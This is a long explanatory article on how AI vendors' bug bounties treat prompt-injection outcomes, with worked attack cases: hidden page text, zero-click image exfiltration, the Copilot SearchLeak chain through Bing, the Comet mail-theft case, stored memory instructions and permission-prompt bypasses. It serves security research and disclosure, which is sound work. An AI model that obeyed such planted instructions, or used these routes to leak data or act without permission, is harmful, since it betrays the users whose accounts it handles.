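# Which prompt-injection outcomes AI vendors accept as bug-bounty findings, and why a page's influence on answers about itself is often excluded

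## How prompt injection works and what a bug bounty pays for

Prompt injection is a security weakness in software that uses large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. It occurs when a model wrongly treats text as instructions and departs from what its user or developer asked. The text may be in a web page, an email or a code repository, and its writer may have no access to the assistant. Since the term was coined in 2022, assistants have gained the ability to open mailboxes, run code and operate a browser where the user is already logged in to other sites, so a successful injection can now do far more damage.

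Many companies that sell these assistants run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. These programmes have to distinguish flaws from normal behaviour, which is hard with prompt injection because an assistant that summarises a page has to let the page's words affect its answer. Vendors therefore look at what happens after an injection succeeds, and they differ on which outcomes qualify.

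### One stream of text

When a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the service fetches the page, combines its text with the user's request and the developer's instructions, and passes everything to the model as one input. Microsoft, explaining its defences in July 2025, attributed the danger to this combination, because whoever controls the page controls part of the input. White text on a white background or non-printing characters can hide the planted text from the user while the model still receives it.

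A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly computes which token is likely to come next until it has produced an answer. Nothing in that calculation marks one stretch of text as a command and another as material to work on. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this with an older flaw, SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a website. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the user's text so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation to enforce, and David C thought it quite possible that prompt injection will never have an equivalent cure.

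Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each part of the input in tags that give its role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person's request, and "tool" for outside material such as web pages. Training is supposed to teach the model to treat tool text as information, never as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal activity follows these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from that activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the words never varied, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then put messages written by real users inside tool tags. If tags governed the model's behaviour, the probe should have classified these messages as tool text. Across four models, it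 gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 per cent and "tool" no more than 20 per cent.

So the models relied on how the text sounded. The same measurement also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through tools) leak a file, the success rate was 2 per cent when the planted command registered least strongly as user text and 70 per cent when it registered most strongly. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest systems.

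A deeper remedy would change the model's architecture. An ordinary model gives a token the same embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of data, so that the model represents data and instructions differently from its first layer onward. In the paper's tests, models separated instructions from data better with this change than without it.

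Training has made crude attacks much less effective. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that fixed, pre-written attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks reused from a public competition now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers' own automated attacker, which adapts to its target, still succeeded reliably, even against models that had looked robust. They tested Gemini without the protections that surround it in Google's products and used mostly harmless actions as the attacker's goal, so the results are weaker evidence about a finished assistant than about the models themselves.

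Tests using injections from live websites gave similar results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built test pages from 32,187 injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real sites between September 2025 and September 2026. Injections replayed unchanged from this collection succeeded on only a few per cent of tasks, but the average success rate reached 78.79 per cent when the researchers revised the wording based on each target agent's responses. Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, but then followed the same injection while carrying out a task.

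### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the person using the assistant types the injected text, usually in their own session. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places the text in content that the assistant will read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the employer's screening software to approve the candidate. Some academics have similarly put requests for a favourable review in their papers to influence reviewers who rely on a language model.

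A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its rules forbid, such as instructions for making a drug. People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, and Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained of constantly seeing the second term used for the first. The methods overlap, since a user can jailbreak a model by imitating the developer's instructions, which Ye and colleagues also count as prompt injection. But the victims differ. Kurakin and colleagues describe the user as the attacker in a jailbreak, while in the injections they study an outsider works against the user or the model's owner. This difference matters because bounty programmes consider who was harmed.

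### From report to payment

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the handling of a flaw into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix. CERT/CC is an American centre that coordinates between researchers and vendors. A bug bounty adds published rules at the start of this process and a payment during it.

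A bug bounty programme's rules set out what is in scope, meaning eligible under the programme. Google has run its vulnerability reward programme (VRP) since November 2010, and an undated copy of its general rules is typical. A flaw is likely to be in scope if it "substantially affects the confidentiality or integrity of user data". Google excludes websites that its partners operate, as well as products of newly acquired companies for the first six months. It also asks researchers not to phish its staff or overload its servers.

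A researcher who finds a possible flaw sends the vendor a report with a proof of concept, a short demonstration that the vendor's engineers can repeat. The vendor then triages the report, initially sorting it as valid, invalid, duplicate or belonging elsewhere. Google doesn't pay for duplicates, only for the first report of a previously unknown flaw.

Vendors pay for a valid report according to the severity of the flaw. Google's standard rewards range from $200 for a lesser flaw in a low-priority product to $101,010 for an attack that executes commands on the servers behind its most sensitive services. Google pays 50% more for an exceptional report and 50% less for a poor one. It also pays less when the victim has to do a lot for the attack to work, when the attacker needs prior access, or when the flaw looks unexploitable in practice.

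The vendor repairs the flaw, and then details are published. Researchers are expected to give the vendor reasonable notice before they go public. Chrome's security team makes security bug records public within roughly 14 weeks of a fix, with some exceptions, according to Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* (August 2026 copy). The flaw may also receive a CVE, a public identifier for a known vulnerability.

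### Why the rules ask for a victim

Google pays for findings that show harm to other people, but it tells researchers to test only on their own accounts. A researcher can meet both conditions by using two test accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. The proof of concept then shows the attacker's account gaining something that belonged to the victim's account.

People who attack their own session usually gain nothing they did not already have. The owner of a blog on Google's Blogger service can run scripts on that blog, and Google does not treat this as a security bug. Chromium likewise treats whatever the user enters into Chrome's AI features as trusted, even a malicious prompt that somebody tricked the user into copying from a website. Someone who reports a direct injection therefore has to show how it affects anything beyond their own session.

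A report also has to demonstrate the effect. Google judges impact by what the report shows, expects "a valid attack scenario", and may reject the report at triage if the problem is unlikely to affect another user. A language model can generate a message saying it sent an email when it sent nothing. A screenshot of that message therefore proves little, and the report needs to show that the email arrived.

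### Trust boundaries and the same-origin rule

Most of the harms that bounties pay for involve a trust boundary, a line in a system that data or commands should cross only with permission. The best-known example on the web is the browser's same-origin policy. A browser tells websites apart by their origin, which is the combination of scheme, host and port. *Same-origin policy*, on web.dev, explains that two pages on the same host have different origins if one uses HTTP and the other HTTPS. A page can usually embed an image or frame from another origin, but its scripts cannot read the contents.

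This is why a person can keep a mailbox open in one tab and a dubious forum in the next. The forum's scripts run in the same browser, but the browser blocks them from reading the mail. *Same Origin Policy*, from the web standards body W3C, describes the aim as letting people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones.

A browsing assistant can read a forum and also open the user's mailbox, because the user is logged in there. A forum post cannot run a script against the mailbox, but it can contain text that the assistant mistakes for a request. *Agentic Browser Security* (Willison, 2025) reports a case that the browser maker Brave found in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. When a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit thread, instructions in one of the posts could make it look up the user's email address in another tab, start an account recovery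 and collect the recovery code from the user's Gmail. Perplexity tried to fix the problem, but Brave later confirmed that the fixes had not worked.

Security engineers have an older name for this pattern, the confused deputy, in which a component uses its privileges on behalf of an attacker who has none. Parker (2025) wrote in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that an unrestricted agent, once compromised, effectively bypasses Chrome's isolation between sites. To restore that isolation, Google added a separate component that never sees untrusted page content and decides, for each task, which origins the agent may read and on which it may also click and type. The first release tracked only the origins where the agent could read, click and type.

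### One page, six outcomes

Take a user who has logged in to a mail account and asks an assistant to summarise a shop's page about a space heater. Somebody has hidden instructions in the page, perhaps the shop itself, perhaps a stranger who posted a customer review. Six things could follow, in rising order:

1. The assistant gives a false summary. It writes that the heater has no safety complaints, although the page lists several.
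2. The summary contains a deceptive link, which looks like the maker's manual and leads to a site that the attacker runs.
3. The assistant opens the user's mail and reads it, but sends nothing.
4. The assistant sends the mail to the attacker.
5. The assistant changes an account setting, such as the address for password recovery.
6. The assistant stores an instruction that acts in later conversations.

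The order only roughly matches how much harm each outcome does. Changing the display language, for example, counts as changing a setting, but most people would mind it less than losing their email.

Outcome (4) is exfiltration, which means sending a victim's data to a place the attacker controls. In one route Microsoft describes, the assistant's answer includes an image whose address contains the stolen text, so the browser sends the text to the attacker when it fetches the image. This attack is called zero-click because the victim doesn't have to click or approve anything. If the stolen text is in the address of an ordinary link instead, it leaks only if the user clicks the link. Outcome (5) is an unauthorised action, in which the assistant uses the user's access to do something the user neither asked for nor approved. Outcome (6) can lead to cross-session leakage, in which information from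 one conversation or user reaches another conversation, another user or an attacker.

Outcome (1) is a case of same-page influence, in which a page or document changes what the assistant says about that page or document and has no further effect. "Same-page influence" is a descriptive label, and vendors use different wording. Microsoft refers to influence that has "no security impact on the user", and Chromium refers to "controlling the AI output". A version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* from before October 2025 had an entry for "misleading, or factually incorrect content" that a person generates in their own session. That entry also covered jailbreaks and the model's ordinary mistakes. When Google replaced those rules for its AI products in October 2025, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* grouped prompt injections, jailbreaks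 and alignment issues as "content-related issues". These phrases vary widely in scope, and the broadest cover much more than a false summary of the heater page.

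## Which outcomes the main programmes accept

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, The Browser Company and Mozilla all pay for prompt injections that send a victim's private data to an attacker or make an assistant act without permission. None of them clearly pays for a false summary of the page that contains the injection. They differ on intermediate outcomes, such as a deceptive link or an instruction that the assistant stores for later. Anthropic doesn't mention prompt injection in its bug bounty policy.

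The companies revise these rules often, so any comparison holds only for the versions compared. Microsoft last revised its *Copilot Bounty Program* on 7 April 2026. The program uses a severity classification for AI flaws that Microsoft introduced in August 2023 in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* and has since revised. The current classification is undated, but Microsoft removed a type of flaw from the bounty in September 2025 to match it, so it was probably in force by then.

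Google opened a separate reward programme for AI products, the AI VRP, in October 2025 and announced it in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) describes a later overhaul, which concerned Android and Chrome. The Browser Company, which makes the Arc and Dia browsers, published its current policy on 20 March 2026. OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for AI safety problems on 25 March, and Anthropic last changed its policy on 7 May 2026. Mozilla's programme, 0DIN, pays for flaws in other companies' AI products. Its rules, *Program Scope*, are undated.

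The table below applies each set of rules to the six outcomes in the heater example. "In" means the company accepts the outcome, and "out" means the company excludes it. "Probably" marks an answer inferred from general wording, and "unstated" means the rules don't give a clear answer. Google's amounts are the highest base rewards for its most important products.

| Outcome | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI | The Browser Company | 0DIN | Anthropic |
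|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False summary | Out | Out | Unstated | Out | Out as an app flaw | Out |
| 2. Deceptive link | Probably out | Probably out | Unstated | Out | Out as an app flaw | Probably out |
| 3. Assistant reads mail, sends nothing | Unstated | Probably out | Unstated | Out | Probably out | Unstated |
| 4. Assistant sends mail to the attacker | In: Critical or Important | In: up to $15,000 | In | In, if automatic | In: $1,000 to $5,000, perhaps more | Unstated |
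| 5. Assistant changes the recovery address | In: Critical or Important | In: up to $20,000 | In | In | In: $2,500 to $7,500 | Unstated |
| 6. Assistant stores an instruction | Unstated | In: up to $5,000 | Unstated | Unstated | Probably in | Unstated |

### Leaks and unauthorised actions

Microsoft counts prompt injection as a vulnerability only if the injected instructions produce unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". It bases severity on what the attacker can do and how much the victim has to do for the attack to work.

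| What the attacker can do | What the victim has to do | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltrate another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Nothing ("zero click") | Critical |
| Exfiltrate another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Something, such as one or more clicks | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the output | Not specified | None |

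Both rated rows require a second user. The heater page meets this requirement because the attacker planted the text and the shopper loses the mail. Microsoft applies the same scale to inputs, such as images, that an attacker has subtly altered to make a model err, so the rating depends mostly on the result and very little on the technique.

Microsoft doesn't explain whether asking the assistant for a summary counts as interaction. The shopper does this but doesn't click on anything, so the comparison table gives two possible ratings for stolen mail and for a changed recovery address.

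Microsoft has lowered its maximum rewards for prompt injection. In November 2024, it offered up to $30,000 for a Critical case of "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection, and up to $12,000 for an Important one. Those limits are now $8,000 and $4,000. The top reward for code injection is still $30,000, and the top reward for information disclosure is $12,000. If a report qualifies for more than one award, Microsoft pays only the highest, so a researcher whose injection leaks data might be able to claim the information-disclosure rate.

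Google sorts accepted findings into eight categories, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The category names and most of the reward caps below come from Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, and the descriptions come mainly from SecurityWeek.

| Category | What qualifies | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changing a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
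| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaking sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Persistently injecting HTML that other users see on a Google-branded site, with no warning that users wrote it | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracting a model's parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Persistently manipulating a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Probably other exfiltration of data | Under $5,000 |
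| Unauthorised usage | Enabling server-side features without authorisation | Under $5,000 |
| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently denying service to others | Under $5,000 |

SecurityWeek describes the attacks but doesn't give all the category names, so the pairing of attacks with categories is based on what the names mean. It is least certain for access control bypass.

The caps apply to what Google calls flagship products: AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. For standard products, such as AI Studio and the coding agent Jules, the cap on rogue actions falls to $15,000, while the cap on sensitive data exfiltration stays the same. Google pays up to $10,000 for sensitive data exfiltration from its other AI products. The $30,000 in headlines such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* includes bonuses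 for a report's quality and novelty.

Google requires a clear security impact. A prompt injection that changes a user's display language would probably not meet that requirement, but one that changes the account's recovery address to the attacker's probably would, because it lets the attacker take over the account.

Mozilla's 0DIN programme uses categories from older work on software security, based on whether an attacker can achieve "arbitrary read, write, or execute through the application". A read violation, in which the application discloses data it should not, such as files, emails or another session's data, earns $1,000 to $5,000. A write violation, in which the application changes or deletes data, earns $2,500 to $7,500. An execute violation, in which the application runs commands or code or acts on outside systems, earns $5,000 to $15,000.

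These categories overlap. Sending the shopper's mail to an attacker is a read violation, but 0DIN also counts network requests to an attacker's servers as execution, so a researcher could argue for the higher range. 0DIN also ranks severity by type of data, with conversation histories and source code at medium and internal documentation at low.

The same attack may also qualify in one product but not in another. 0DIN's list of eligible applications includes Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet and several coding tools. It also includes Gemini in Google Workspace, but with the unexplained note "Prompt Injection: N/A".

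OpenAI accepts reports that an attacker's text can hijack a user's agent and make it perform a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. The attack must work at least half the time. These reports fall under OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which covers problems that pose a real risk "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". OpenAI's teams can move reports between this programme and the older security one. Microsoft instead treats the same kind of leak as an ordinary vulnerability with a severity rating.

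The Browser Company has the strictest wording. It accepts an injection only if the report shows "demonstrable and specific harm to a user", and the injected text must cause that harm by "automatically" (the company's emphasis) exfiltrating sensitive data or by taking unauthorised actions as the user. An attack that reveals only the user's IP address or location doesn't qualify, nor does one that needs the user to click "allow".

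Google and 0DIN both pay more for unauthorised changes than for leaks, while Microsoft gives the two the same severity. Neither approach seems preferable in general. A leaked mailbox can contain password-reset links, which may let the attacker take over accounts. The victim also can't take back leaked data, whereas a changed setting is sometimes easy to reverse.

### A one-click flaw that Microsoft rated Critical

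A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how loosely Microsoft applies its own table. The security company Varonis found the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, in Copilot's enterprise search, which looks through an organisation's mail, meetings and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains how the attack worked:

1. The attacker sent the victim a link to a genuine Microsoft address, with instructions for Copilot in the part of the link that normally holds a search query.
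2. The victim clicked the link. Copilot followed the instructions, searched the victim's mailbox and began an answer containing an image whose address included what it had found.
3. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it acted only once the answer was complete. The browser had already requested the image by then.
4. The browser would load images only from approved sites. Bing was one of them, and Bing's image-search service passed the request on to the attacker's server, along with the stolen text.

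The victim only had to click once, without typing or approving anything. Under Microsoft's table, an injection that exfiltrates data after one click is Important, but Microsoft's advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026), lists the severity as Critical.

The advisory confirms that the attack requires a click. Its score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10, lists user interaction as required. Microsoft scored the flaw 6.5, which is medium, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, as The Hacker News reported in *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails*. A log of changes to the entry, *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), shows that the two assessments differ in one respect: the database's analysts recorded that the attack needed no user interaction. Varonis' account supports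 Microsoft on this point.

Microsoft doesn't explain the Critical rating. It may have made an exception, since it describes the table as a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. A link to a real Microsoft domain is easy to send and hard for a filter to catch. Another possibility is that Microsoft used a different classification, since it has a separate severity classification for online services, and the advisory describes the flaw as command injection leading to information disclosure, without mentioning prompt injection.

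The way Microsoft publishes cloud flaws makes it hard to tell how unusual this case is. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft promised to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install, but it made no such promise for less severe ones. CVE-2026-42824 was a flaw of this kind, which Microsoft had already fixed on its own servers. If Microsoft rates other one-click injections as Important and fixes them in the same way, many may never appear in the public record.

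A high severity rating doesn't guarantee that a bounty is available. Microsoft's Copilot bounty covers the consumer assistant on personal accounts. Microsoft also ran a bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, but only for participants in a live hacking event between 17 February and 18 March 2026. A flaw outside a particular programme may still earn an award under Microsoft's Standard Award Policy.

### Mail that the assistant reads but does not send

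If the heater page makes the assistant read the shopper's email and nothing further happens, the injection has already crossed a trust boundary, because text from a shop's website has caused the assistant to open private mail. Most programmes still expect a report to show that the data was also sent elsewhere.

The Browser Company explicitly excludes data that the assistant reads into its context window (the text the model is currently working on), unless the data then reaches a destination that the attacker controls. 0DIN's "read violation" category requires the application to disclose the data as well as read it. Google's category for sensitive data also requires a leak.

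Microsoft and OpenAI have broader rules that might cover opening somebody's mailbox. It might be a "privileged action" under Microsoft's table, which doesn't define that phrase. OpenAI has a general category for potentially harmful actions by its agents, but a report has to show "plausible and material harm", which is difficult if the mail never leaves the session. A researcher who can open the mailbox therefore has a good reason to look for a way to send the data out.

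### Deceptive links

The programmes treat a link that carries stolen text in its URL differently from a link to a fake website, where data leaks only if the victim types it in.

A link containing stolen text fits Microsoft's description of exfiltration that needs one or more clicks, so it should be rated Important. The Browser Company would probably reject the same link because the leak isn't automatic. 0DIN's policy falls between the two. It treats attacks that need no interaction as more severe than those that rely on deceiving the victim, but it excludes attacks for needing interaction only if the victim must give an explicit instruction, such as pasting a prompt into the agent.

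The fake manual in the heater example seems closest to Google's phishing category, but a link in one shopper's summary would probably fail at least one of the category's conditions, most likely persistence. SecurityWeek reports that the injected HTML must persist, reach other users and appear on a Google-branded site without a warning about user-generated content. Google must also find the attack convincing.

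Microsoft has no phishing category for AI flaws. A link to a fake site is manipulated output, which has no severity rating. A researcher could argue that the victim's password is also "data" and that typing it in is "some user interaction". Microsoft doesn't address this argument, but its Copilot bounty excludes flaws that need "extensive or unlikely user actions", and signing in to a fake site might count as one.

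### Instructions that the assistant stores

Google is the only one of the six companies with a category for injections that change what the assistant keeps for later sessions. It calls this context manipulation, defines it as persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment, and pays up to $5,000 for it, a quarter of the maximum for rogue actions.

Elsewhere a researcher has to fit the finding into a broader category. 0DIN's write violation category covers unauthorised changes to data, which probably include an instruction stored in an assistant's saved memory. Microsoft defines inference manipulation as interference with "individual inference requests" that doesn't change the model itself. A stored instruction leaves the model unchanged but affects many requests, so it meets only part of that definition. OpenAI and The Browser Company would accept the finding if the stored instruction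 later led to a data leak or an unauthorised action, but neither explains whether storing it is enough.

### Manipulated answers

The companies exclude false summaries in different ways, and the wording affects what a researcher can do next. Microsoft lists the problem separately, among content-related issues. It decides whether to investigate these but gives them no severity rating. One category, information integrity, covers false or misleading content "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding". A shop that hides safety complaints about its heater certainly means to deceive, but it is doubtful whether one shopper's summary affects "public understanding".

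Microsoft might therefore investigate a report about the heater page but wouldn't pay for it. The Copilot bounty excludes content-related issues and requires at least Moderate severity. Researchers can still send these reports through the same portal by selecting "AI derived harm" as the impact.

Microsoft has also tightened the wording of its bounty. The November 2024 version excluded injections that affected only the attacker or produced content that only the attacker saw. That exclusion didn't cover the shopper's false summary, which a victim sees, although a separate one for inaccurate chat responses probably did. Microsoft now excludes any injection without "a security impact on users other than the attacker", so it is no longer enough that someone else sees the false summary.

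The Browser Company states its exclusions most explicitly. It excludes injections that lead to misinformation, unexpected behaviour or the assistant failing to do its job. It also excludes changes to the assistant's tone or persona without a concrete security impact, and the use of invisible text to show the assistant something different from what the user sees. Presumably this last exclusion means only that hiding text isn't a flaw in itself, since hidden text is a common way to deliver the leaks the company does accept.

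0DIN has a separate bounty category for flaws in models, where it directs attacks that affect only a model's output. It calls these attacks "jailbreaks". A false summary of a heater affects only output, but it isn't really a jailbreak, because the model hasn't produced anything its rules forbid. It therefore fits poorly in both halves of the programme.

OpenAI probably gives a researcher the most room to argue. It excludes jailbreaks and breaches of its content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, but it may reward an unlisted flaw, case by case, if the flaw offers a direct path to user harm and has a specific remedy. Someone who buys a dangerous heater because the assistant left out the safety complaints could be badly hurt, so harm is at least arguable. A specific remedy is harder to offer if prompt injection can never be fully fixed, which David C of the National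 Cyber Security Centre thought quite possible.

### Is prompt injection in scope at Google?

Press reports on Google's AI VRP appear to contradict one another. SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections were not in scope, while TechRadar listed them among the vulnerabilities the programme covered. A researcher who read only the SecurityWeek article might discard a valid finding.

The confusion arises because Google's categories describe an attack's results, and prompt injection is a method that can produce many different results. Google considers content-related issues unsuitable for a reward programme, and SecurityWeek counted all prompt injections among them. But injections can also trigger actions. According to Particle.news, the attacks Google says qualify include an indirect injection that unlocks a smart lock through Google Home and one that summarises a victim's emails and sends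 them to an attacker.

So an indirect injection is in scope when it has one of the listed effects, but not when it only changes an answer. A direct injection is normally out of scope because it has no victim.

That rule of thumb has an exception when somebody uses a direct injection to obtain another person's data. Microsoft calls this input extraction, in which a specially written prompt makes a model reveal part of what another user entered. Microsoft rates it Important if the exposed text is confidential and Low if it is general or public.

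In criteria published in October 2023, Google accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the state of the victim's account or assets. It already excluded misleading content from a person's own session. Google accepted tampering with a model's training data only if the model's output was then used to change a victim's account or data.

Google's 2023 criteria also accepted some manipulated output if a decision depended on it. They covered injections into tools whose responses served "to make decisions that directly affect victim users", an entry with no obvious successor in the 2025 categories. David C's example of the job applicant with a hidden line in a CV comes close to this. The injection changes only what the software reports about that CV, which is same-page influence, but an employer acts on the report and other applicants may lose the job. It is unclear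 whether those applicants would count as "victim users", because they may never have used the software.

The prompt-attack entries in Google's 2023 rules didn't mention stealing a user's mail. A researcher who had managed it would have had to rely on a general entry for anything that clearly met Google's standards for a security or abuse issue. The 2025 rules made leaks a separate category, with the second-highest reward. By then Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products.

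### What Anthropic leaves unstated

Anthropic says its bounty is for vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and code". The programme excludes issues with model content and responses, including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives a separate email address for reporting safety problems. A false summary is a problem with a response, so it's out of scope. An injection that sends a user's mail to an attacker is harder to classify. The leak is a security failure, but it may have begun with the model misreading a web page, and the company's code may have worked as intended.

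Anthropic does accept one kind of report that could involve an injection. Its programming agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before running certain commands, and in May 2026 Anthropic still welcomed reports of ways to bypass the permission prompt. It warned that it was already working on a broader fix and would probably close many of these reports as duplicates. A researcher whose injection makes Claude Code run such a command without asking could therefore report it as a flaw in the permission system. The policy has no similar route for an injection that leaks data without bypassing a permission prompt.

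## The case for excluding a page's influence on answers about it

Browser makers have the most developed reasons for not paying for a false summary of the heater page. A page's author already controls what the page says, so they gain nothing new by also changing the assistant's answer about it. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, sets out much of this reasoning in its security FAQ. The Browser Company's bounty rules closely match this reasoning.

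### The trust-boundary argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The user asked the assistant to read the page.
2. A summary has to depend on what the page contains.
3. The page's author already controls what the page says.
4. Changing the summary therefore gives the author no new access, and nothing crosses a trust boundary.

Suppose the shop wants the summary to leave out the safety complaints. It can hide an instruction in the page, but it can also delete the complaints. Even a perfectly secure assistant would then leave them out. Deleting them might be dishonest or even illegal, but nobody would report it as a flaw in the assistant. On this view, the injection is a roundabout way to get the same summary. Stealing the shopper's mail is different, because no edit to the page would make a secure assistant send the mail to the shop.

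Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* similarly require developers to assume that anyone who controls part of a model's input controls all of its output. Chrome's engineers therefore expect a hostile page to produce a hostile summary, and they put the protection around the model, for example by handling its output in an isolated process or restricting it to simple types such as a list of numbers. A false summary of the heater page violates neither of the guidelines' two main security goals, which are to stop attackers from running code and to stop one origin from learning a user's information from another.

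### Chrome's rules for AI features

Chromium added a section on AI features to its FAQ in late August 2025. Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome* covered the change when it went live and mentioned an archived copy from late August that lacked the section. Dev.ua's retelling of that article, *Google quietly sets new AI security rules in Chrome*, has a 27 August time stamp in its web address, so the section was probably live by then. The wording was the same in December 2025 and August 2026, although Google had meanwhile enabled Gemini in Chrome to click and type on websites.

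The section opens with the broad rule that Chrome "does not treat misleading, misaligned or unsafe model output as a vulnerability". Chromium asks people to report such output through Chrome's feedback buttons. The section then covers specific cases.

| What the researcher reports | Security bug in Chrome? | Chromium's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text, images or embedded frames on a page change the answer | Not without further harm | AI features use page content, so its influence is expected |
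| Invisible content changes the answer | No | Chrome may filter it but cannot catch all of it |
| Text in a URL changes the answer | Not without further harm | AI features may use URLs |
| The answer contains a link that leaks data if the user follows it | No | Pages can already supply links, and the user has to act |
| Page content makes the assistant leak data or take an unintended action | Possibly | None given |
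| Page content makes a script run inside the AI feature | Possibly | Chrome should clean the output before displaying it |

Chromium doesn't consider control of the output through page content or URLs a security issue "unless some further harm to a user can be demonstrated". It doesn't define "further harm", but the leaks and unintended actions in the table presumably qualify. It is less clear whether an injury from a dangerous heater would qualify, because the injury is a harm but results from misleading output, which the opening exclusion covers.

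The same requirement applies outside AI. In a June 2026 copy of its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, Chromium asks everyone who reports a Chrome flaw to explain its security consequences or the harm to users. For an injection, Chromium also wants a recording from a fresh session and all files used in the demonstration. A fresh session helps rule out earlier conversation as the cause of the result.

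Chromium gives almost the same explanation for URLs as for page content, but the explanation fits URLs less well because a page's author doesn't control every link to the page. Anyone can add text to the end of a link to the heater page and send it to a shopper. The page may look the same, but the assistant could receive the added text too. Varonis' attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot began with instructions in a link, but it qualified as a vulnerability because it went on to steal mail.

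Chromium's reasoning about links is only partly convincing. It argues that web pages can already supply links and redirect visitors, so getting a user to follow a link through an AI feature "does not add a new attack surface". That is true of a link to a fake manual, which the shop could have put on its own page. But a link written by the assistant can contain information from the user's mailbox or an earlier conversation, which a link on the shop's page normally can't, so clicking it could leak that information. A better reason for the exclusion is that Chrome limits where AI features can navigate and requires the user to act before it follows a link that could leak data. When a leak requires a click, Microsoft lowers its severity but still treats it as a vulnerability.

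The entry on scripts concerns cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in a place that the browser trusts. Windows Report misread the entry as a rule about insecure code that the assistant writes for a user. Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini's camera, mic, and file access* (2026) shows why Chromium treats code in the assistant's panel differently from false text there. A browser extension with few permissions could inject code into Chrome's Gemini panel and gain the panel's access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone. False text in the panel gives an attacker none of that access. Google fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-0628, in January 2026.

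### The Browser Company's exclusions

The exclusions in The Browser Company's March 2026 policy have a similar effect, but the company gives no reasons for them. Three of them are relevant to the trust-boundary argument.

The company excludes misinformation from injections, as well as inaccurate, biased or invented output from the assistant, unless that output leads to a data leak or an unauthorised action. Because both are excluded, whoever triages a report doesn't have to work out whether the page or the model caused a mistake. That would be difficult, since a model can misdescribe a heater without any help from an attacker.

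The exclusion for pages that show the assistant something different from what the user sees covers "dynamic changes" as well as invisible text. For example, a page might show one version to the shopper and another to the assistant. The trust-boundary argument partly supports this exclusion, since the shop controls both versions.

The argument doesn't justify excluding injections that make the assistant read data without sending it to an attacker. An injection that opens the shopper's mail, for example, has already crossed a trust boundary. Excluding it requires a different justification, perhaps that nobody has lost anything yet, because the mail belongs to the shopper and only the shopper's own assistant has read it.

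For "computer use", in which the assistant operates a website by clicking and typing, the company has a separate rule. A report has to show at least one of two things:

- the injection of data that the user was not shown
- the insertion of data into an origin other than that of the main page or the destination on display

Suppose the assistant is filling in the heater shop's order form. If an injection makes it type the shopper's phone number into a visible field on the shop's own page, the vendor would probably reject the report, because the shopper can see both the number and the site receiving it. If the assistant types the number into an advertising company's frame, the data goes to a different origin and the report could qualify.

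The phrase "injection of data not presented to the user" could mean data that the assistant enters without showing it to the user, or hidden instructions that reach the assistant. On the second reading, hidden text would help a computer-use report be accepted, even though the company excludes hidden text as a finding in itself. The two rules are compatible because an assistant that operates a website can do more damage than one that only describes it.

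### The comparison with misleading interfaces
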